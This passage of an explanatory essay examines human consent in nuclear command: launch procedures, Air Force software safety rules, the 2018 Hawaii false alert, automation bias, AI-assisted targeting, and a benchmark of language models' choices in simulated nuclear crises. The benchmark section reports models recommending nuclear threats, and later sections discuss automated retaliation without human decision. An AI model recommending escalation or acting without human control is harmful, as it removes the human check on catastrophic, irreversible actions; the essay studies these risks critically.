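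The steps in which the officers consent to a launch stayed manual. The crew authenticates messages, according to Nuclear Companion's list of launch steps and other accounts of the procedure, although another passage on the site says the computer does. After the crew enters the unlock code, the computer uses it to generate six letters and shows three to each officer, who must type them within a time limit. To launch, the officers must operate the key and three switches within two seconds of one another.

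A former launch officer wrote in the comments that the computer that receives orders has no electronic link to the launch controls, so a person has to read the order and act on it. He had served on earlier consoles, but the site's author accepted the point. If he is right, a fault in the message software could show a crew a false order but could not launch a missile.

The gain in speed may have had a small drawback, because a REACT crew relies on the program to decide which messages are duplicates, while a crew with several printed copies of an order could check that they matched. Another former officer, who had commanded a crew on the previous console, doubted that there was any gain. He wrote that his deputy could reach the printed messages from his seat and that his crew would have been faster, though he was judging REACT from a video.

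### Two deliberate acts

The Air Force has written rules for the programs that carry out such steps. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) requires every signal that readies a weapon for use to start with the deliberate act of an authorized person. It defines consent as a necessary and reversible step of this kind. Among its requirements are the following:

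- The program may send the final launch or release signal only after "two distinct human affirmations" that the operator cannot make by accident.
- A single action must be enough to withdraw consent at any time before launch or release.
- Commands that make the weapon safe take priority over all other messages.
- The program may not store the signal that begins arming in usable form. It assembles the signal only after an operator acts, and erases it after sending.
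- The program may not try to correct a wrong authorization code, apart from standard error correction in transmission.

These rules make a launch harder to start than to stop. The manual also tells designers to avoid systems that proceed unless somebody intervenes, such as one that begins arming a weapon automatically unless the operator flips a switch. The Minuteman timer that lets a single launch vote take effect is close to such a system, although a crew still has to cast the vote.

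One person can give both affirmations. A pilot who starts to arm a weapon and then releases it would satisfy the rule. The manual's standard for human intent is also lenient. Aircraft mission-planning software needs no nuclear safety certification, because the operator supplies the intent by entering the targets. An operator who copies a wrong target from that software would therefore meet the requirement.

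A companion manual on hardware and system design contains the requirement for a second person. The Air Force amended the manual, which covers missiles and aircraft, in its *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023). An aircraft with several crew members must have separate consent controls, far enough apart that different people have to operate them. If one person is to fly such an aircraft in combat, the crew may bypass this arrangement before takeoff but not in flight.

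For land-based missiles, the companion manual makes several Minuteman safeguards general requirements. Before an emergency action message arrives, the system must not contain enough information to launch. Every launch control point on the ground must receive a visible and audible warning when somebody tries to operate the launch controls, and must be able to inhibit an unauthorized command.

The memorandum changed one word of the missile rules. The earlier text barred any one operator from sending "the authorization or launch command signal," and the new text replaced "or" with "and." Read literally, the new text would let one officer send either signal alone, but not both. The memorandum gave no reason for the change, which may have been only editorial. The change was due to expire after a year unless the Air Force wrote it into the manual.

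### A second organization checks the code

Officers cannot watch what a program is doing the way they can watch a colleague turn a key. The Air Force has therefore extended the two-person idea to software through both custody and independent analysis.

The U.S. Air Force (2001) put certified software under the instruction that governs critical components, which brought it under the two-person rule. The rule makes it harder for a technician to swap a disk unnoticed, but it does not help if the software was already flawed, because the second person cannot see the flaw. The software manual adds encryption or digital signatures for software in transit, and a record of changes that nobody can forge.

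The Air Force checks the content of the most critical programs through a nuclear safety cross-check analysis. The organization that performs it must be independent of the developer in management, money and technical work. The two cannot belong to the same company. The developer may not put a former member of the checking team on its own team for at least three years, or for the length of the latest release cycle if that is longer. The analysis has four main steps:

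1. The checkers write their own tests from the safety requirements, including tests that look for sabotage.
2. They obtain the programming tools from the original suppliers and not from the developer.
3. They rebuild the program from its source code and compare it, bit for bit, with the version the developer delivered.
4. They report errors without revealing which tests found them. If something looks like sabotage, they report it directly to the Air Force Safety Center.

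The developer never sees the tests, so it cannot write a program just to pass them. The missile officers at Malmstrom could memorize leaked answers because they took the same tests as their colleagues.

Less critical software gets a lighter independent analysis, which assumes that any errors are unintentional. For updates that the Safety Center thinks are unlikely to affect nuclear functions, the developer may run the tests itself. The manual forbids releasing updates to critical software as soon as the developer's own tests pass, a practice called continuous delivery. Other software in the same weapon system may be updated this way if data flows only outward from the critical part.

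This is a stronger check than a second officer in a launch center, who hears the same message and has only minutes to judge it. But the checkers and the developer work from the same list of safety requirements, so the analysis could miss a danger that nobody listed. They also use the same programming tools, including the compiler, which turns source code into a working program. A flaw in the compiler would appear in both versions, so the bit-for-bit comparison would not catch it. The manual does not require compilers to be certified, but it does require developers to buy them in a way that hides their purpose from the supplier. This protects against targeted sabotage but not against ordinary bugs.

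### The current rules and Sentinel

The software manual dates from March 2020 and was amended in August 2022. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reported that over 80 experts met for three days to rewrite it. According to a photo caption, the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the work took place in June 2025 and publication was expected later that year. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the old edition. The Pentagon has also reissued the four surety standards that both manuals are based on. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the aim is to manage surety and cybersecurity risks together.

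The next launch consoles will be for Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman. In February 2026, the U.S. Air Force (2026) described plans to completely replace the missile, launch systems and command equipment, and to build new command centers for each missile wing. It planned a first test launch from a pad in 2027. In June, contractors broke ground near Kimball, Nebraska, on more than 20 miles of pilot corridor for Sentinel's fiber-optic cables. In its report on the groundbreaking, the U.S. Air Force (2026) said it expects to lay thousands of miles of cable.

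According to The Vanguard USA's summary of an October 9 Air Force notice, the Air Force wants to build the new launch centers on the sites of today's Missile Alert Facilities, the surface buildings above the Minuteman launch centers. It also wants to dig new silos, because converting the old ones proved too costly and risky. The environmental review of these plans should finish in spring 2028.

These announcements do not cover how Sentinel crews will consent to a launch, including whether they will turn keys or vote between centers. The design criteria are the best public guide, although the Air Force can approve exceptions. The chapter on ground-launched missiles requires more than one operator, a code from outside and the ability to inhibit a launch from every control point, but it does not require votes from two centers. Two officers in one capsule could therefore satisfy its published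 text. The criteria also refer to numerical limits on the chance of an unauthorized launch. The manual omits these limits, which might in practice require a second crew.

### Hawaii, January 13, 2018

At 8:05 a.m. on January 13, 2018, a supervisor finishing the midnight shift at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began an unannounced missile drill. According to MPR News (2018), he started it by telephoning the day shift officers. The officers were supposed to understand that it was an exercise, but his message included the words "This is not a drill."

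One warning officer opened the alert program, selected the live missile alert from a menu, and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt. At 8:07, phones and broadcast stations across the state carried the text "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

Early explanations attributed the alert to a wrong menu selection, but the Federal Communications Commission found that the officer had mistaken the drill for an attack. In January, according to Next TV's *FCC*, the commission's investigators considered it unclear whether he had been mistaken or had known about the drill and sent the alert by accident. The final report accepted his account. It named his "failure to hear and/or properly understand" that the exercise was a test as the primary human error, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites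 human error*.

The FCC also blamed the agency, which had no procedure to prevent a single person from mistakenly sending a missile alert. The two shift supervisors had misunderstood each other, so the drill ran without enough supervision. Hawaii's own investigators similarly cited "insufficient management controls, poor computer software design, and human factors," according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

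According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert*, the state agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the systems that had carried the alert. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators on behalf of the FCC that this delay had made the panic worse. The state had no plan for correcting a false alert. The valid cancellation of the 1971 false alert had taken about as long.

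The Air Force's principle that a single action should be enough to withdraw consent suits weapons because stopping a launch leaves a weapon in a safe state. It would work less well for warnings, because wrongly canceling a genuine one would bring people out of shelter as a missile approached. Canceling a warning therefore also needs a second person, but the agency has to write the message and the procedure beforehand so that two people can send the cancellation within a minute or two.

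### Asking the same person again

After the false alert, the agency began requiring a second warning officer to confirm a ballistic missile alert before it went out. A confirmation prompt and a second officer protect against different errors.

A confirmation prompt has the same person check his own action. This helps if his hand slipped, because he can see that the screen doesn't match what he meant to do, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief about what is happening. The Hawaii officer believed that a missile was coming, so he answered yes, and he would have given the same answer to a more emphatic prompt or a second one.

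Requiring a second officer's approval might not have prevented the false alert. The drill message went to several people. A colleague who had realized it was an exercise would have stopped the alert, but one who had misheard it in the same way would have confirmed the error. Also requiring a code that only the military headquarters tracking missiles could supply would have avoided this problem, because the officer would not have had the code even if he was sure the attack was real.

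Invented numbers show how much these differences matter. Suppose that in 10,000 drills an officer would send a live alert 10 times by a slip and 10 times because he believed that the attack was real. Suppose also that:

- a prompt catches nine slips in ten;
- a second officer also catches nine slips in ten, but shares the first officer's mistaken belief half the time;
- the headquarters wrongly supplies its code once in 100 requests.

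| Safeguard | False alerts from slips | False alerts from mistaken belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Prompt | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Second officer who heard the same call | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Code from outside | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Even a perfect prompt would leave 10 false alerts. The outside code does best, but only if it arrives separately from the warning it is supposed to confirm. In 1971 the operator sent the wrong tape, which already contained the correct code word, so the code gave no independent confirmation. An outside code can also delay a genuine warning, and if the line to headquarters is down, the officer cannot warn anybody. Consulting a colleague at the next desk takes only seconds.

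The steps on the REACT console differ in the same way. The six letters that the two officers type show that both workstations are in use and that somebody is paying attention, but they add no outside information, because the computer has just displayed them. The key and switches require a second person, who can refuse. Only the unlock code must come from outside the capsule, so two officers who both believe a false order cannot supply it themselves.

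## Human approval of machine recommendations

The Air Force's software rules require two deliberate human acts before a program may send a launch signal, but the people acting need not have reached the judgment themselves. If software sorts the sensor data, describes the threat and drafts the options, officers can genuinely consent to a conclusion they had little part in reaching.

A required human signature would still identify who approved the action and prevent a program from proceeding alone. Whether it would also add delay and a second judgment depends on how people respond to a machine's answer. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such answers without enough checking automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good machine advice in favor of one's own judgment.

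### Two people reading one screen

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation. Around 2000 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues gave people simulated flight tasks with automated aids that sometimes failed. Some participants overlooked problems the aid had not flagged, and others followed the aid's instructions even when their other instruments contradicted them. Two-person crews made both errors about as often as people working alone. Training that warned participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to overlook unflagged problems. A follow-up with professional pilots also found no clear benefit from a second crew member.

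These experiments are old, and they used gauges and alarms rather than software that writes fluent assessments. But they tested the assumption behind the two-person rule, that a second person will notice what the first one misses.

Two officers who look at the same display can correct each other's misreadings, but if the display itself is wrong, their agreement gives no more protection than the votes of Minuteman crews who have all received the same false message. A written conclusion may be worse than raw data because it gives both officers the same interpretation to start from, whereas they might interpret a set of radar tracks differently and look again.

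The second officer's judgment is more independent if he uses a source that the software did not process, or if he records his own view before seeing the software's recommendation. Recording a view first takes little effort and would show how often officers change their minds to agree with the software.

### A survey experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a design of this kind in a survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten images in which some or all of the aircraft's features were obscured.

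In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether it came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. They followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they followed an algorithm still in testing more often than a human still in training. Harder images made them about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to the algorithm's answer.

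The results fit the study's prediction that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it most. On an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent at the bottom, peaked at 25 percent in the middle, and fell to 16 percent at the top. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19, 29 and 22 percent. If this pattern holds for officers, a short introductory course on AI could make them trust it more than no course would.

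The experiment is weaker evidence of bias than its title suggests. Its main measure counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had averaged only 2.65 out of 5 in practice, with clear images and no time limit. That is 53 percent on questions with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The drop at the top of the index is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

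Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the general public because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and nobody yet has decades of experience with AI. Their defense is reasonable for the task they studied but less so for a trained launch crew or a president's advisers. The experiment also gave each person one adviser and did not test pairs.

Real units have made similar mistakes. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot air defense system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organization that usually favored the automatic settings.

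### Approvals in twenty seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, unnamed intelligence officers, said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mostly to check that the person was male. They also said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

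The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to settle from official records what the software did or how much checking followed.

If the officers' account is right, the approvals were real but added almost no delay and very little judgment. Twenty seconds is enough to notice that a target is a woman when the file says a man, but not to evaluate why the system marked that person. The pressure to approve quickly came partly from the number of targets. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 100 targets finishes in about 33 minutes, while one who spends 20 minutes on each needs about 33 hours. When software produces recommendations faster than people can examine them, a commander has to either slow the operation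 or accept less thorough checks.

According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), AI also greatly sped up American targeting in the 2026 war against Iran, where the military used it to analyze intelligence and identify potential targets. Agahi links this use of AI to the bombing of a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on February 28. More than 150 people died, and at least 123 of the dead were children. She takes the strike as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. But bad intelligence also misleads officers who use no AI, so the strike alone does not show how much the software contributed.

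Unlike in these cases, the president would approve one nuclear order rather than hundreds, and the pressure would come from the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 discussion among more than 60 specialists in Washington. One panelist argued that a slow response to a possible escalation can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels takes time and imposes restraint. The report contrasts this with the Defense Department's "AI-first" strategy, which treats adoption as a race.

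AI that quickly processes satellite and radar data could also give decision-makers more time to think, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. This is plausible when a missile's flight time sets the deadline, since any time saved on analysis can be used for deliberation. The extra time is lost if commanders respond to faster analysis by expecting a faster decision.

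Much of the delay in older nuclear procedures came from steps that a hurried officer could not skip, such as waiting for a code to arrive from elsewhere. When the only delay is the time someone takes to think, a superior can shorten it by asking for an answer sooner.

### Better warnings and the missing context

The strongest argument for AI in nuclear command is that it could help identify false alarms. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a broken part. A program that looks for broken parts could add a partly independent check, because it would examine the equipment that produced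 the warning instead of repeating the warning.

Chris McGuire, a former American official, told ChinaTalk that calls to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether are "profoundly wrong". He expects large benefits for early warning and detection, and wants to prohibit AI only from the decision to use the weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) similarly argues for using AI in planning and predictive maintenance while preserving human judgment in critical decisions.

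Detecting a launch is easier than deciding what it means, which requires political and military context that a sensor program may lack. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty on September 26, 1983, when the warning system reported five incoming missiles. He correctly judged the report to be an error. By his own later account, he doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles. He reached that doubt without a second officer, using knowledge that the warning system lacked.

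Some accounts overstate what would have happened if he had trusted the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that a report up the chain could have led Soviet leaders to order retaliation immediately. Podvig's evidence that the leaders meant to wait for nuclear explosions makes this less likely, but a false alarm that reached them in a tense year would still have been dangerous.

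Outsiders can't easily judge how far the American military has gone in using AI. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to its mission because it helps staff interpret large amounts of data. This is compatible with the low priority that Scharre and Depp described if Strategic Command uses AI mostly to analyze information for its staff and little in the system that carries orders.

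### What language models choose in simulated crises

If staff use language models to draft assessments or options, the models' tendencies matter. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios based on scholarship about real crises. Of these scenarios, 76 concerned escalation and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every prompt to every model five times, with the possible answers in random order, and collected 380,560 responses.

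In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The main measure was how often it chose either nuclear option, which ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these choices were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2 percent or more of its responses, and Claude never did.

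The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the wording of the prompt did. Across all models, the nuclear options made up 31 percent of responses when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, since the models' reasoning often relied on each state's stated policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased the rate of nuclear responses by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

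The models also often disagreed with themselves.

| Model | Prompts on which all five answers matched | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

If two officers separately put the same question to the same model as a cross-check, different answers would be a useful warning not to rely on either, but matching answers would show only that the model is consistent. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, at 1.9 percent. Consulting a different company's model would give a more independent check, but the two models often differ, and the benchmark has no correct answers to settle which to believe.

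Jensen and colleagues also summarize earlier simulations. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in war games among invented nations, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In a simulation by Payne, models leading opposing states reduced their violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options.

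### What such tests cannot establish

ChinaTalk's introduction to its interview describes AI systems as more trigger-happy than humans in war games. Lamparth's comparison provides some support for that claim in conventional crises. The new benchmark can't support it because nobody gave human experts the same scenarios, so a 20 percent rate of nuclear threats might be higher or lower than a panel of officers would produce.

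The format also leaves out most of what governments do in a crisis. The models could not ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message. When the researchers reran a sample with a "none of the above" option, the models chose it in 19 percent of escalation responses. Many of these answers combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. The results apply only to questions in English and to the model versions tested, several of which developers have since replaced. A military system with its own instructions, documents and tools might behave differently.

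The tests also measure what a model recommends, not whether a person follows the recommendation. Jensen and colleagues list that question as a task for future research. Without such studies, nobody can say whether a model that readily suggests nuclear threats would lead an experienced planner to suggest more of them.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects more broadly that simulations in which a model decides on a nuclear strike depict something no government is likely to allow. On this view, AI is already raising the risk that people will choose war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. This is a fair criticism of press coverage of such studies, but it applies less to the benchmark, whose designers worry about advice that shapes a human decision.

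Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture all of nuclear command during a real crisis. He considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, and recommends following the precautionary principle.

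### What governments have promised

The American promise to keep people in control entered the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review as a minor addition. McGuire recalls suggesting it while at the White House in mid-2021, after a national commission on AI had recommended restrictions. Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do otherwise. It reached the review partly because those officials had bigger concerns.

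*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects the wording of the later commitments, which differ in how much of the process they cover.

| Date | Commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| 2022 | Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
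| November 2024 | Statements by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 2024 | US legislation | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23 | Urges nuclear states to publish policies that command systems with AI will stay under human control and not start decisions on nuclear use themselves |
| May 2026 | Russian report to the Nonproliferation Treaty conference | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" |
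| 2026 | US report to the same conference | The same scope as in 2022, "in all cases" |

The American commitment is much broader than the US–China statement because the word "informing" extends it to the warnings and assessments that reach the president. A president who approved an option drafted by software, in response to an attack identified by software, would still comply with the US–China statement. Even the American commitment requires only that a person take part. It does not specify what that person must see or how much time they must have, so a 20-second approval might satisfy it.

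Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement with China an agreement, but he considered it a success that both governments' accounts contained identical sentences. The American pledge had looked vulnerable when the Pentagon reverted to the 2018 posture review, which predates the pledge, but the American report to the treaty conference restated it. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January that Russia had made no such pledge. Russia's report later gave human judgment a "decisive role," though that is vaguer than a human in the loop. Jensen and colleagues list statements of some form from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

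None of these measures is internationally binding. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, Congress can amend its law, and a president can change a policy. The United States proposed language on human control of nuclear weapons for a 2023 declaration on military AI but dropped it from the published version. The 2026 treaty conference ended without a consensus document, as the previous two had.

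### From a promise to a procedure

According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026), by September 2026 there was a growing consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in authorizing a launch, but there were no agreed definitions and no means of holding governments to it. The nuclear powers had not held sustained talks on how each would put the principle into practice. A War on the Rocks commentary argued that ruling out an AI that takes control of the weapons does little to reduce the real risk of unintended launches, which could arise from poorly tested software elsewhere in the system. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human judgment into operational safeguards.

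The most concrete proposals are what Kimball calls firebreaks. Programs that help with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, and governments would not use AI to select targets for nuclear war plans or choose new ones during a war. He also wants nuclear-armed states to give a standing group of experts regular reports on the AI tools those states use, and independent auditors to check that the states follow good practice.

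A physical gap is easier to check than a person's state of mind. An inspector with access could in principle confirm that no cable runs from a warning computer to a launch console, but would struggle to confirm that an officer had really thought about a recommendation. A firebreak also guards only against software that launches by itself, not against a false assessment that a president believes.

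The February roundtable produced a more useful proposal for that danger, a testing regime for AI in nuclear systems that would measure how well people and software perform together. Exercises could, for example, include false recommendations and record how often officers reject them. If a unit approved nearly all of them, its human in the loop would not be working as a safeguard. The officers would have to not know which recommendations were false, or they would prepare for the test, as Malmstrom's missile crews did.

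Other governments would not see the results of national testing. The Federation of American Scientists warned that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's weapons, and no state will readily let a rival inspect its command software. National testing can still protect a country from its own mistakes, and governments that reported to an expert group would at least have to define their terms.

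### The argument for an automated response

A few American specialists have argued for giving machines more authority. In 2019 Adam Lowther, who had helped investigate the cheating at Malmstrom, and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American "dead hand". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), they believed that deterrence depends on an assured ability to "detect, decide, and direct" a second strike, and that the balance was shifting against the United States. They have since repeated the proposal.

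Supporters of automation point to hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones, which could leave a president too little time to respond. An enemy might then hope to destroy the command system before anyone could order retaliation. If retaliation were certain, a first strike would gain nothing. The best argument for an automatic system, also made for Perimeter, is that it takes pressure off a leader who faces an unconfirmed warning.

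The argument for automated retaliation depends on the system never mistaking something else for an attack. Designers would have almost no real data on nuclear war to train it with, and it might act before anyone could correct it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value in minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be reversed. An enemy might also hack the system to disable it or provoke a launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliation highly risky and recommends against it.

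If the worry is that an attack would cut off the president, better communications and delegation to surviving officers would help and, unlike an automatic response, would keep people in the decision. Soviet leaders chose this course with Perimeter.

### Automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz describe a different temptation: a leader might hand the decision to a machine to make a nuclear threat more credible, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The prospect of retaliation would not stop a computer unless its programmers designed it to.

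One experiment used a fictional scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, he has announced that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

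In a September 2023 survey of 800 British adults, those who read about an automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about a non-automated one. In the first group, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent in the second. Support for crossing it was still between 42 and 47 percent. The researchers had expected the automated version to increase support for military spending and opposition to nuclear disarmament, but it did not significantly increase either.

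That survey told participants outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that statement for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024, and used the milder wording again with 117 members of Parliament that October. Because this last group was so small, each member read both versions in random order. All three studies produced some evidence that automation strengthens a threat, but the researchers call that evidence somewhat inconsistent.

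The experiments assume that everyone knows the system is switched on, which would be hard to ensure in a real crisis. Opponents would know that a government claiming to have automated its weapons might be bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a small probability that the system is on could make an opponent more cautious. A leader would also have to accept that a faulty sensor, or a flight of NATO aircraft on another mission, could start a nuclear war against his wishes. Many would refuse, which supports the view in AI Frontiers that governments will not delegate the decision.

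*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls automation incredibly dangerous and urges governments to take seriously the risk that a rival will try it. Its result nevertheless weakens the belief that every nuclear power has the same interest in keeping people in charge. A state that wants to frighten its neighbors might gain from appearing to have given up control. It would have the same difficulty convincing others as a state that pledges to keep control, because outsiders cannot inspect the software in either case.
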